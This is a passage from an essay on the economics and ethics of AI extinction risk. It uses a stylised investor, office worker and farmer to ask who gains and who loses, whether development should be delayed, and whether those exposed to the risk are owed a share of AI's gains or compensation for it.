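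Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more extreme result. They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year without superhuman AI with one in which AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow much faster. If growth reaches 30% a year and people discount the future at 3%, their representative person should tolerate about a 45% risk of extinction when welfare is logarithmic, but only about 1 in 100,000 when the equivalent of γ is 2. They consider the second assumption the realistic one, and contrast its result with some AI company leaders' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of human extinction.

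The 1 in 100,000 figure depends heavily on how good life already is. On the scale Growiec and Prettner use, a consumption level of 1 makes life no better than death, and their results imply that the representative person starts at about 47,000. She is already so close to the maximum well-being the scale allows that even enormous growth can hardly help her. If she started at 50 instead, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 1%. So the model supports caution when extra money quickly loses its value, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

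### What a representative person hides

All these models assign the harms and benefits of AI to a single typical person. This is convenient if everyone's prospects are similar, but it can hide the inequality at issue here.

Averaging the three people in the example gives a representative person with a *G* of about 8.5 and a break-even risk of about 17%. If *p* is 15%, she gains, so a planner who looked only at her would approve the project, even though the office worker loses 1.75 years and the farmer 5.66. She gains only because the investor gains 11 years.

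The average also depends on how many people of each kind there are. If the world had 19 office workers and 80 farmers for every investor, the average *G* would be about 1.5 and the break-even risk about 3.5%. At a *p* of 5%, the typical person would now lose, even though the investor, the office worker and the farmer would each have the same prospect as before.

Jones expects the poor to gamble more readily than the rich, because additional consumption does them more good. In his logarithmic model, a farmer who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American has a *v* of about 2, so at a δ of 1% the farmer needs only about 2% growth to make the risk worthwhile. But that growth has to be in the farmer's own consumption. If AI makes America grow by 10% and the farmer's village by 1%, the American should want to go ahead and the farmer should want to stop, even though the farmer would be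 keener than the American if both got 10%.

The version with γ at 2 can't describe the farmer. It is fitted to the average American, and it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh as much, or about $5,700 a year. A great many people live on less than that and would disagree that their lives are worse than death.

A similar problem affects estimates of how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build AI and values an average American life at $10 million, as US agencies do. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his main case, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade to cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions,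 the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, though in about a third it is zero because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it.

These calculations count only the people spending the money. They are a good argument that Americans should spend more on safety for their own sake, and a lower *p* would protect the farmer just as much. But applying the method to the whole world would require a dollar value for his life. Poor people can't pay much to avoid a risk, so a value based on what he could pay would be far lower than the value for an American facing the same danger.

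Growiec and Prettner recognise that people can differ, and their formula can range from caring only about total consumption to caring only about the worst-off person. Their calculations, however, use a representative individual. They also observe that a few leaders of AI companies may make the decision, and that these people's past business success suggests they are more willing than most to take risks. Someone with the investor's prospects and an unusual willingness to take risks does not represent the farmer well.

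### Never, later, or with shared gains

So far the alternative to building AI has been never building it, which few people propose. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. Other baselines are therefore worth testing for the three people.

Suppose that ten more years of safety work would cut *p* from 5% to 2%, and that the delay would reduce everyone's *G* by a fifth. Each person would then lose 30 remaining years in a catastrophe instead of 40. The investor's prospect from building later, compared with never building, is 0.98 × 16 − 0.02 × 30 = 15.08. Building now gives him 17, so he gains 1.92 by not waiting.

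Or suppose developers build AI now but share the gains, so that the investor's *G* is 18, the farmer's is 4, and the office worker's stays at 5. The farmer gains more than the investor gives up because the same money does more good for a poor man. The table shows how each person fares if developers build now and share nothing, compared with each alternative.

| Baseline | Investor | Office worker | Farmer |
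|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI | +17 | +2.75 | −1.62 |
| Building ten years later | +1.92 | −0.57 | −1.33 |
| Building now with shared gains | +1.9 | 0 | −3.42 |

The office worker would rather have AI now than never have it, but she would prefer to wait. So a company that tells her she is better off than she would be without AI may be right and still give her a worse deal than she could have had.

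In the last row the danger cancels out, since *p* is the same whether or not anyone shares. The farmer is worse off by (1 − *p*) × 3.6 years, which is a loss unless extinction is certain, so even someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe has to answer this complaint.

The appropriate baseline depends partly on who is deciding. Governments acting together could choose to delay, so they should compare building now with delaying. A single company can argue that its rivals wouldn't wait, but it should still use the shared-gains baseline, because it can share its own profits whatever its rivals do, even if that leaves it less to spend on the race.

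People also differ over how long a delay should be. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year while people continue to die of other causes. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death now, and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. If waiting helps at all, the delay that gives people the most expected years is

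(1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the treatment. For a person who might not, *m*₁ can be replaced by 1 divided by her average remaining lifespan after a successful launch, which is 40 + 1,360*a* years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 5% of its current level each year, and no discounting, the results are:

| Chance of getting the treatment | Best delay | Risk at launch |
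|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 10% | None | 20% |
| 1% | 17 years | 8% |
| 0.1% | 57 years | 1% |

People who face the same danger can thus want launch dates more than half a century apart. Those who are sure of getting the treatment should want an early launch, while those who probably won't get it should wait until the risk is small, because a successful launch would change so little for them. Bostrom's conclusion that the poor should favour speed is correct on his assumptions, but changing only the assumption about who gets the treatment can reverse it.

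Based on his more detailed models, he favours a pause once developers have the finished system and can test it, because he expects safety research to advance fastest then. He therefore expects a pause of some months or a few years at that stage to improve safety more than the same pause today. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects, or let computing power build up until progress resumed with a dangerous jump. In the example, such a pause might fail to reduce *p*, or even raise it, while everyone still lost part of *G*.

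### The victims of delay

Delay can also kill people. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and some of them might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner. A woman who dies of cancer in the third year of a pause has lost as much as someone who dies in a catastrophe. She may well be poor, and she didn't agree to the pause any more than the farmer agreed to the risk.

The pause may have been right despite her death, since it may have prevented many others. Among eight billion people, each percentage point of *p* is 80 million expected deaths. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every other death from its first day, a year's delay would prevent more deaths among existing people than it caused if it reduced *p* by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the new medicine would have reached only a tenth of the dying in that year, a reduction of 0.08 points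 would be enough. So the case for haste is weakest when few people would get the treatment, and a developer who argues for haste on behalf of those who would die during a delay needs some reason to think his medicine would have reached them.

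## Which test of fairness the arrangement must pass

Net prospects show who gains and who loses, but judging whether the result is fair requires a further rule. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, which give conflicting answers even for three people. The table shows five options for the investor, the office worker and the farmer, with results in good years compared with never building AI. As before, *p* is 5% if developers build AI now and 2% if they wait ten years, and everyone loses a fifth of their gains by waiting.

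| | Investor | Office worker | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now, keep the gains | +17 | +2.75 | −1.62 | +18.13 |
| Build later, keep the gains | +15.08 | +3.32 | −0.29 | +18.11 |
| Build now, share the gains | +15.1 | +2.75 | +1.8 | +19.65 |
| Build later, share the gains | +13.51 | +3.32 | +2.54 | +19.37 |

### The greatest total

The simplest rule is to maximise the total expected benefit, on the grounds that everyone's good matters equally. Building now and keeping the gains passes this test because it beats never building by 18.13 years. American regulators follow a version of this rule. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, traces it to a 1981 executive order in which Ronald Reagan told federal agencies to maximise net benefits to society. Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed it.

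Adding up the years assumes that a good year for the farmer is worth as much as a good year for the investor. In the 1930s many economists doubted that anyone could make such comparisons scientifically, and in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to avoid them. Under the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do.

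The investor could easily compensate the farmer. The farmer breaks even if his gain from successful AI rises from 0.4 to about 2.1 good years. In the example, each good year the investor gives up provides the farmer with 1.8, so the investor would need to give up less than one of his 20 extra years. The project therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test too.

Amartya Sen objected to tests that ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers. If the winners do compensate them, nobody loses, and we don't need a special test to see that the change is good. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should care that they could have.

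The total doesn't show who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Ahteensuu (2012), in *Intra- and interpersonal risk trade-offs*, observes that weighing costs against benefits seems justified when both fall on one person, but not when one person bears the costs and another gets the benefits. The farmer bears a danger mostly for the investor's gain.

This rule does not always favour the rich, though. The project passes here only because the example has one farmer for every investor. With 19 office workers and 80 farmers per investor, the total falls to about −60 years, and anyone maximising it would choose never to build rather than build now and keep the gains.

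### No expected losers

Morgan-Knapp proposes a stricter rule. He starts from *contractualism*, the view that people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected. Suppose a factory's pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer. About two will die, and once they are dying they could object. But a rule that let every eventual victim object would forbid driving and almost everything else.

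Morgan-Knapp therefore considers what people could accept beforehand, when they know only the odds. If each of the million expects the factory to do her more good than harm, she has no good reason to refuse. Someone who expects to lose has a reason to refuse, however much others stand to gain. He concludes that governments should allow risky activities only in ways that leave nobody with a negative expected value.

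Building now and keeping the gains breaks this rule because the farmer loses. Waiting ten years and keeping the gains nearly eliminates his loss, but he still loses 0.29 years. If the gains are shared, both building now and waiting pass.

Like Hansson's condition, this rule seems to give a veto to anyone who loses. The Amish, for example, avoid modern transport, so air travel exposes them to a tiny risk from falling planes and gives them no benefit. No safety measure can remove that risk completely. Morgan-Knapp replies that a government can let the planes fly, tax air travel, and spend the money on something the Amish want, such as better medical care or support for their schools. On this view, people who expect to lose can claim full compensation but can't veto the activity.

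Developers could satisfy the farmer in the same two ways, by making AI safer or by giving him more:

| Probability of extinction, *p* | Gain the farmer needs to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 good years |
| 3% | 1.2 good years |
| 1% | 0.4 good years |

He already gets 0.4 years, so developers who refused to share anything would have to bring *p* down to about 1%.

This reply works less well for AI than for air travel. The Amish need only a small payment because their risk is tiny, but giving two good years to each of several billion people would be enormously expensive. Some people would also refuse any payment. A contented monk may want nothing that money or AI could bring him, and it seems excessive to let him stop the project. Contractualists usually avoid this by considering the reasons people in a given position generally have, not each person's actual tastes. That removes the monk's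 veto, but it might also remove the veto of someone whose unusual objection is a good one.

The rule can also be too easy to satisfy. If the farmer's gain were 2.2 years, he would have a net gain of about a month, while the investor would gain roughly 16 years. An extra dollar helps the poor most, so they are the cheapest people to compensate, and Morgan-Knapp recognises that his rule could lead people to impose more risks on them. He also admits that it doesn't account for the past injustices that made many of them poor, but he doesn't think this refutes it as a rule about risk.

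### Equal prospects

An ex ante egalitarian wants people's net prospects to be equal, as the chances are in Diamond's coin toss, so she would reject a deal that gives the farmer a month and the investor 16 years.

The investor and the farmer face the same *p* and have the same 40 years to lose, so the difference between their net prospects is

(1 − *p*)(*G*₁ − *G*₂),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are their gains if AI succeeds. Their expected losses have cancelled out. Equal prospects therefore require equal gains, even though the egalitarian began with a view about risk. The gap is 18.62 years if developers build now and keep the gains, and 13.3 if they share them, so both options fail. If the farmer were also more exposed than the investor, he would need a *larger* gain. With the exposures of 0.70 and 0.55 used earlier, he would need about four months more.

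Never building AI passes the test perfectly, because everyone's net prospect is zero. An arrangement in which developers build AI now and then destroy everything the investor and the office worker gain beyond the farmer's 0.4 years also passes, because all three would expect a net loss of 1.62 years. Derek Parfit called this kind of difficulty the *levelling-down objection*. A change can increase equality by harming some people and helping nobody, and it is hard to see what is good about that.

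Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so destroying the gains would be better in one respect but much worse overall. This position is coherent, but an egalitarian who takes it can no longer insist that an arrangement must give people equal prospects to be acceptable. She has to weigh the inequality against what people gain.

### Priority for the worst prospect

Parfit's alternative was to give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. This doesn't require anyone to value equality for its own sake, so it gives no reason to destroy the investor's gains. In the most extreme version, only the worst prospect matters.

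John Rawls argued for this kind of caution. Both he and John Harsanyi imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing who in it they would be. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone. Someone with those odds of being the investor, the office worker or the farmer would choose building AI and keeping the gains over never building it, because the first option adds about six years on average. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, explains why Rawls disagreed. Rawls thought it wrong to treat the choice as a gamble with known odds when people's whole lives are at stake and some could end up permanently disadvantaged. He had them choose as if they had no idea how likely they were to be any particular person, and make the worst position as good as possible.

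In the example, the farmer is the worst-off person whenever anyone builds AI. He gets −1.62 if developers build now and keep the gains, so never building is better for him. Sharing the gains now is better again, at +1.8, and waiting ten years before sharing them is his best option in the table, at +2.54. Someone who wanted the greatest total would instead choose sharing now. The farmer's years are presumably also poorer than the investor's, which gives anyone who prioritises the worse off another reason to attend to him.

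Bostrom's case for an earlier launch on behalf of the worse off doesn't apply here, because the farmer gets too little from AI.

Judging only by the worst prospect can produce absurd results when sharing is impossible. If *p* were 1.1%, the farmer would expect to lose about 16 days and the investor would expect to gain more than 19 years, yet the rule would still forbid the project. A milder form of priority avoids this but may not help the farmer much. At a *p* of 5%, his loss would have to count more than twelve times as much as the other two people's gains for never building to be better. If there were 80 farmers per investor, never building would be better without any extra weight.

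### Whose complaint is stronger?

Morgan-Knapp lets the farmer object whenever he expects to lose. Most other contractualists would also consider what the investor loses if the farmer gets his way. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that two restrictions do most of the work:

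- People may object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together.
- Nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

For example, suppose killing a man called Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. His complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong no matter how many of them there are.

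*Ex ante contractualism* applies this method to risk by discounting each harm by its probability. Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar have defended versions of it. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, but Frick thinks this choice is permissible because it gives every child a better prospect.

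Under this method, the farmer starts with the weakest complaint of the three, even though contractualists want to stop people sacrificing individuals for the general good. He loses 1.62 expected years if the project goes ahead, whereas the investor loses 17 and the office worker 2.75 if a government bans AI.

More farmers wouldn't change this, because ex ante contractualism doesn't let them combine their complaints. That restriction protects the investor here, as it protected Bob from ten million uncomfortable people. With 80 farmers for every investor, the total counts heavily against the project, but ex ante contractualism still permits it.

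The farmer could argue that a loss matters more than a forgone gain. A ban would leave the investor with the 40 good years he already has, but the project puts the farmer's existing years in danger. James similarly suggests that forgone benefits should count only in appropriate contexts. For the farmer's argument to succeed, each year he loses would have to count more than ten times as much as each year the investor forgoes. That is a high ratio, but people sometimes accept one as high in ordinary morality. A surgeon may not take a healthy man's kidney just because somebody else would benefit from it ten times as much. The distinction between losses and forgone gains is less helpful in the case of a dying woman whom AI might have cured, because a ban would make her forgo the rest of her life.

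Giving extra weight to the worse off could also favour the farmer. A ban leaves the investor rich, with 40 good years ahead, while the project leaves the farmer poor, with 38.38. The farmer would have the stronger complaint if complaints were judged mainly by how badly off each person ends up. If they were judged mainly by how much each person loses, his poverty would again have to make his complaint count more than ten times as much to outweigh the investor's.

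Neither adjustment is necessary if developers can share the gains. If they build now and keep the gains, the farmer is 3.42 years worse off than if they share them, whereas the investor loses only 1.9 years if they share. The farmer therefore has the stronger complaint against keeping the gains. The investor can't object that he would lose 17 years under a ban, because sharing leaves him with most of those years.

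Endörfer makes the same point about air travel. People living under flight paths can reject a principle that allows flights without compensation if one with compensation would give passengers the same benefits. The comparison is less simple for AI because sharing leaves the investor worse off, but he loses less than the farmer gains. If sharing is delayed by ten years instead of starting now, the investor loses 1.59 years and the farmer gains only 0.74, so ex ante contractualists would favour sharing now, while someone who looked only at the worst prospect would wait.

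Endörfer has a serious objection to discounting harms in this way. In a case he borrows from Kumar, debris from a plane severs the arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer. Everyone under the flight paths had a one in a million chance of such an injury, and full compensation for it would be $500,000. Before anyone is hurt, a promise of $500,000 to each victim is worth 50 cents to each person at risk. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer that promise to an immediate payment of 50 cents, and should apparently prefer an immediate payment of one dollar to the promise. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that the dollar he received was his compensation.

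A defender of discounting could reply that everyone has a separate duty to help Jeb. But if that duty is worth $500,000 to him, contractualists who count his injury in full can allow air travel too, and discounting loses its main advantage. If the duty only requires someone to drive him to hospital, discounting is still callous.

For this and other reasons, some philosophers prefer *ex post contractualism*, which gives a foreseeable harm its full weight even if nobody yet knows whom it will hit. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should adopt it. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under.

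The choice matters a good deal for an AI-made pandemic, which would leave many people in Jeb's position, but perhaps less for extinction. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Falling debris qualifies because we can expect about ten injuries among the ten million people under the flight paths. A 5% chance of extinction does not qualify, because there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer allows that even ex post contractualists might discount such a harm, but it would be odd to give full weight to ten injuries and discount a threat to eight billion lives. His threshold seems better suited to scattered accidents than to a catastrophe that kills everyone or no one.

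### When everyone gains, but very unequally

If developers build AI now and share the gains, the farmer gains 1.8 expected years and the investor 15.1. This is the hardest case because nobody expects to lose, but the farmer can still ask why the investor gets so much more.

The levelling-down objection rules out answering the farmer by banning the project for its unequal gains. A ban would leave all three people worse off. In Bostrom and colleagues' terms, it would be *Pareto inferior*, meaning that another option is better for somebody and worse for nobody. But the farmer needn't want a ban. He wants a larger share, which would make him better off, so the objection gives the investor no reason to refuse him.

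The investor needs some positive claim to what he keeps, and people usually base such a claim on effort, skill or capital. Effort is the weakest basis, because many AI engineers work very hard, but so do farmers. The options in the earlier example would also have made an assistant who joined Anthropic in 2024 hundreds of thousands of dollars richer regardless of how hard she worked.

Skill is a better basis for deserving a large share of the gains, since few people can build advanced AI and many could benefit from it. Rawls argued that nobody deserves the talents they were born with. That seems too sweeping to most people, who think a good surgeon deserves her salary. Still, an engineer can deserve a high salary without deserving whatever her shares happen to be worth after an IPO.

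The investor has a stronger case for keeping what his capital earned. He gave up other uses for the money, he might have lost all of it, and without people like him there would be no gains to share. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to what they get through voluntary exchange, however unequal the result. But the farmer never exchanged anything with the investor, and Nozick himself thought that people who impose some kinds of risk must compensate those they endanger. He defined full compensation as enough to make a person no worse off than he would otherwise have been. If that standard applied to expected losses, the farmer would be owed enough to break even, and the investor could keep the rest.

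The farmer can reasonably ask why he should only break even. An investor who risks his money expects a share of the profits if the project succeeds, not just his money back. The farmer has risked his life for the same project, so if risking money counts as a contribution that earns a share, risking a life should too.

Developers can't build AI without endangering the farmer. The investor could object that this danger contributes nothing, since AI needs electricity but would work just as well if the farmer were safe. That is true, but a factory doesn't need its neighbours to breathe fumes either, and it still uses their air to get rid of its waste. It would have to pay for that use if the neighbours owned the air. If developers had to buy the farmer's permission, he would presumably want more than the minimum that made the risk worth taking.

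An imaginary market in permissions supports paying the farmer more than his break-even amount, but it doesn't establish how much more. Anyone who could stop the whole project might hold out for nearly all the profit, and if eight billion people had that power, nobody would build anything.

People can be owed a reward for bearing a risk they didn't choose, even though people usually earn rewards for things they decide to do. Most people think a country owes conscripts pay and pensions for the danger they faced, and if anything, their lack of choice makes their claim stronger.

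The investor's best reply is that he risked his life as well as his money. If risk to life earns a share, he should get both that share and a return on his capital. Suppose the project makes $300 after everyone has broken even, with half rewarding risk to life and half rewarding work and capital. Each of the three gets $50 for the risk, and most of the remaining $150 goes to the investor. The even split is arbitrary, but the farmer is entitled to more than breaking even if risk gets any weight, and the investor may have more than the farmer if capital gets any weight.

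### The difference principle and national borders

Rawls's *difference principle*, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), sets a more definite limit on inequality. It permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The farmer should therefore get as much as possible, but not so much that investors stop funding the AI he gains from.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a 10% levy on AI profits gives the farmer a net prospect of +1.8, a 40% levy gives him +4, and an 80% levy gives him only +1 because many investors leave. Under the difference principle, the levy should be 40%, even if the investor still ends up far ahead. A 10% levy would be enough for Morgan-Knapp, since nobody expects to lose, but not for Rawls, since the farmer could have had more.

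Investors' case for keeping a large share of the gains depends on how much they must be paid to invest. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that superintelligence would increase economic growth rates by several orders of magnitude. If it did, investors could give up most of the gains and still earn a very large return, so the need for incentives would justify much less inequality.

Rawls meant the difference principle to govern the basic institutions of a single society, such as its tax and property laws, but the farmer lives in a different country from most of the developers. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls rejected applying it across borders. He imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it unacceptable to tax the first country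 to enrich the second. He did accept a duty to help struggling societies establish decent institutions, but this duty ends once they have them.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge wanted to extend the difference principle to the whole world. They argued that trade, finance and international rules already tie people into one economic system, which shapes a poor farmer's life whether he likes it or not. Thomas Nagel sided with Rawls, arguing that the special demands of economic equality arise among people who live under a common government that acts in their name.

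The farmer's claim doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. Rawls's example is persuasive because each country lives with the consequences of its own choices. If industrialising had made the first country very rich but exposed both countries to a 5% chance of extinction, people in the second could reasonably have asked for a share of the wealth. So someone who agrees with Rawls about ordinary inequality between countries can still think the farmer has a claim to some of the gains from AI. This claim is narrower than Beitz's or Pogge's, since it gives him no share of wealth that other people made without endangering him.

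### Equality in catastrophe

All these rules judge the project by people's prospects. Someone might prefer to wait and judge it by what people actually get. If developers build now and keep the gains, there are two possible outcomes:

| Good years remaining | Investor | Office worker | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI causes extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI succeeds | 60 | 45 | 40.4 |

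Extinction leaves everyone equal, and inequality appears only if AI succeeds. Someone who cared only about equal outcomes would therefore have to prefer extinction to success, and would think the project fairer the more dangerous it was. The expected gap between the investor and the farmer falls from 18.62 years when the probability of extinction, *p*, is 5% to 9.8 years when it is 50%, and to zero when extinction is certain.

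No sensible egalitarian believes this, because egalitarians also care how well people's lives go. But extinction is the most extreme case of levelling down, and judging prospects instead of outcomes doesn't by itself avoid the problem, since the gap between the two men's prospects shrinks in exactly the same way as *p* rises.

Judging by outcomes alone also makes the farmer's complaint disappear. If AI succeeds, he has 0.4 more good years than he would have had without it, so he can't point to any loss. If AI causes extinction, he is dead, and so is everyone who might have complained for him. Yet when the developers decided to go ahead, he could expect to lose 1.62 years. If a drunk driver speeds through a village without hitting anyone, the villagers can still complain that he put them in danger. The farmer has the same sort of complaint, and he can only make it before the outcome is known.

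## What is owed to people exposed to the risk

The farmer can object only before anyone knows how the gamble turns out, so any response to his objection has to reach him before then too. Courts mostly compensate people after they have been harmed. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg pays for the injury but pays nothing to the other cyclists he nearly hit. This is tolerable because the injured cyclist is alive to sue and the driver has insurance. But if AI killed a tenth of humanity and a court gave Anthropic's entire $1.5 trillion to the families of the dead, they would receive less than $1,900 per death.

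### The Risk Compensation Principle

For cases like this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, based on the *probable* harm. They think this matters most when full compensation after the event is impossible, perhaps because the victim is dead or whoever harmed them can't pay. For AI, they would include at least everyone alive when the dangerous transition occurs.

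The principle is only that policymakers should "consider" compensation. It doesn't specify how much people should get or who should pay. Bostrom and colleagues warn in a note that charging for harms to others while ignoring benefits to others could create worse incentives than ignoring both. Suppose a laboratory expects a profit of $10 million from a new vaccine. The work exposes outsiders to expected harm worth $15 million, but the vaccine will bring $40 million of benefits to people who don't pay the laboratory. If nobody charges or subsidises the laboratory, it goes ahead, and society gains an expected $35 million. If it has to pay for the harm and gets nothing for the wider benefits, it expects to lose $5 million and drops the project.

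The warning is relevant to AI, especially if developers keep as little of its value as Nordhaus's innovators did. It may change who should pay the farmer, but he still has a claim to be paid. Governments could reward developers for the wider benefits, or collect his compensation from everyone who gains, including the office worker. Steigleder similarly suggests that society should insure people who are hurt by risky practices, with those who gain more from a practice paying more into the fund. That works when a few people are hurt and the rest can help them. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so the fund would have to pay people beforehand.

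### The smallest payment that would be enough

At the least, the farmer should not expect to lose. At a *p* of 5%, he expects to lose 1.62 good years, so a payment that he gets beforehand and enjoys whatever happens must be worth that much. A payment that arrives only if AI succeeds must be worth more, 1.62 / 0.95 or about 1.71 good years, because there is a 5% chance that it never comes. That payment raises his gain if AI succeeds from 0.4 to about 2.11 good years.

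The timing makes little difference at 5%, but a great deal when the danger is larger:

| Probability of extinction, *p* | Extra good years needed, if paid beforehand | Extra good years needed, if paid only on success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 7.68 | 9.60 |
| 50% | 19.80 | 39.60 |

These figures hold only if developers keep their promises. If the farmer thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, the promised payment has to double, to about 3.4 years at a *p* of 5%.

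A person compensated beforehand must be able to enjoy the money before the catastrophe could happen. If the danger is ten years away, giving him the equivalent of 1.62 extra good years means making each of those ten years 16% better. If it is two years away, each year has to be 81% better. A pension would be poor compensation because he would lose it in an extinction, so a clinic that opens next month would be much better.

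The rival tests all require at least that each person break even. An ex ante egalitarian would want the three people to gain equally, which means about 8.47 years each from the total of 25.4. This assumes that a year taken from one person gives another exactly one year. If the investor's money does more good for the farmer, as in the earlier example, everyone could gain somewhat more.

### Whether sharing would make developers more careful

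Equal sharing would also change what the investor wants. If he keeps his full gain of 20 years, his break-even risk is 33%. If he shares equally, his gain is 8.47 years and his break-even risk is 8.47 / 48.47, or about 17%. Growiec and Prettner note that leaders of AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% and kept building. An investor who kept all his gains could believe any figure in that range and still want to go ahead for his own sake, but one who shared equally would want to stop if he believed a figure in the upper half.

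He would also be more willing to wait. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay, he preferred not to wait by a margin of 1.92 years. With a gain of 8.47, he still prefers not to wait, but the margin is only about two days. The minimum payment has almost no such effect, because he gives up less than a year and his break-even risk stays at 32%.

Sharing has the opposite effect on other people, raising the farmer's break-even risk from 1% to 17% and the office worker's from 11% to 17%. So equal sharing encourages caution if investors decide whether to build AI, but more risk-taking if farmers do. This is no reason to keep the farmer poor, because a share of the gains would give him a good reason to accept more risk.

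The effect on the investor also depends on what he gives up. If AI's main benefit is a cheap drug that slows ageing, he can share it with everyone and still live just as long, so he has as much reason to hurry as before. It is also unclear whether money drives the people in charge. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, but they are still racing to develop AI.

Competition is a bigger problem. Suppose *p* is 25% and the investor would get 8.47 years if his company succeeded. His net prospect is then −3.65 years, so he would rather nobody built AI. But if his company drops out while its rivals continue, and he gets none of their gains, his net prospect is −10 years, because the danger is unchanged. So he wants his company to continue even though he would prefer that everyone stopped. Elon Musk seems to reason this way. According to *An International Agreement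 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would happen without him.

The investor's choice changes if everyone gets 8.47 years whichever company wins. He then loses nothing by dropping out, and he is better off if doing so lowers *p* even slightly. If it lowered *p* to 20%, for example, his net prospect would improve to about −1.2. One company can't achieve this by sharing its own profits, because its owners would still lose their gains if a rival won. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches a related result with a mathematical model in which teams can win by skimping on safety. The danger grows with how much each team minds another team winning, which the paper calls enmity. Sharing the prize should reduce enmity between companies.

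Benefit sharing would probably do less to slow a race between states. A government that fears a rival's army will still fear it if the rival offers a share of the profits. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a race can make developers less willing to accept delays or to use control methods that reduce performance, and a military race gives them even less reason to wait. Benefit sharing may make it easier for governments to agree to slow down, but they would still have to negotiate the agreement and check that everyone kept it.

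### Claims that do not depend on danger

People might have a claim to some of AI's gains even if AI were perfectly safe. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) begins with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept them secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The forceps did not endanger anyone outside the Chamberlens' practice, so if the family wronged those people, it did so by withholding a benefit.

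Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technologies. They give five arguments:

- Everyone has human rights to goods such as food, health care and education, and people often need technology to get them.
- Someone who can do enormous good at little cost to herself ought to do it, and hoarding a powerful technology wastes human potential.
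- A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. That is unfair, and technology can help to correct it.
- AI grows out of a "global tree of knowledge", from Leibniz's binary logic to today's public universities, and those who profit from this common stock should give something back.
- Trade rules and treaties bind people into one coercive economy that treats many of them unjustly, and technologists who profit from it share a responsibility to put that right.

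None of these arguments is decisive alone, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit. The argument from human rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and AI is not yet necessary for meeting most of them. The argument from doing good at little cost is hard to apply to a technology that costs so much to build, though they reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains. Many people who think the lottery of birth is unfair deny that unfairness alone obliges anyone to act. Robert Nozick also denied that someone who passively benefits from other people's work must pay for it. The reply to Nozick is better, because AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale.

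The tree of knowledge argument is also hard to apply to people who seem to have contributed nothing, such as small children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical policy is to benefit everyone. That is a sensible way to distribute benefits, but it doesn't show that these people have earned anything.

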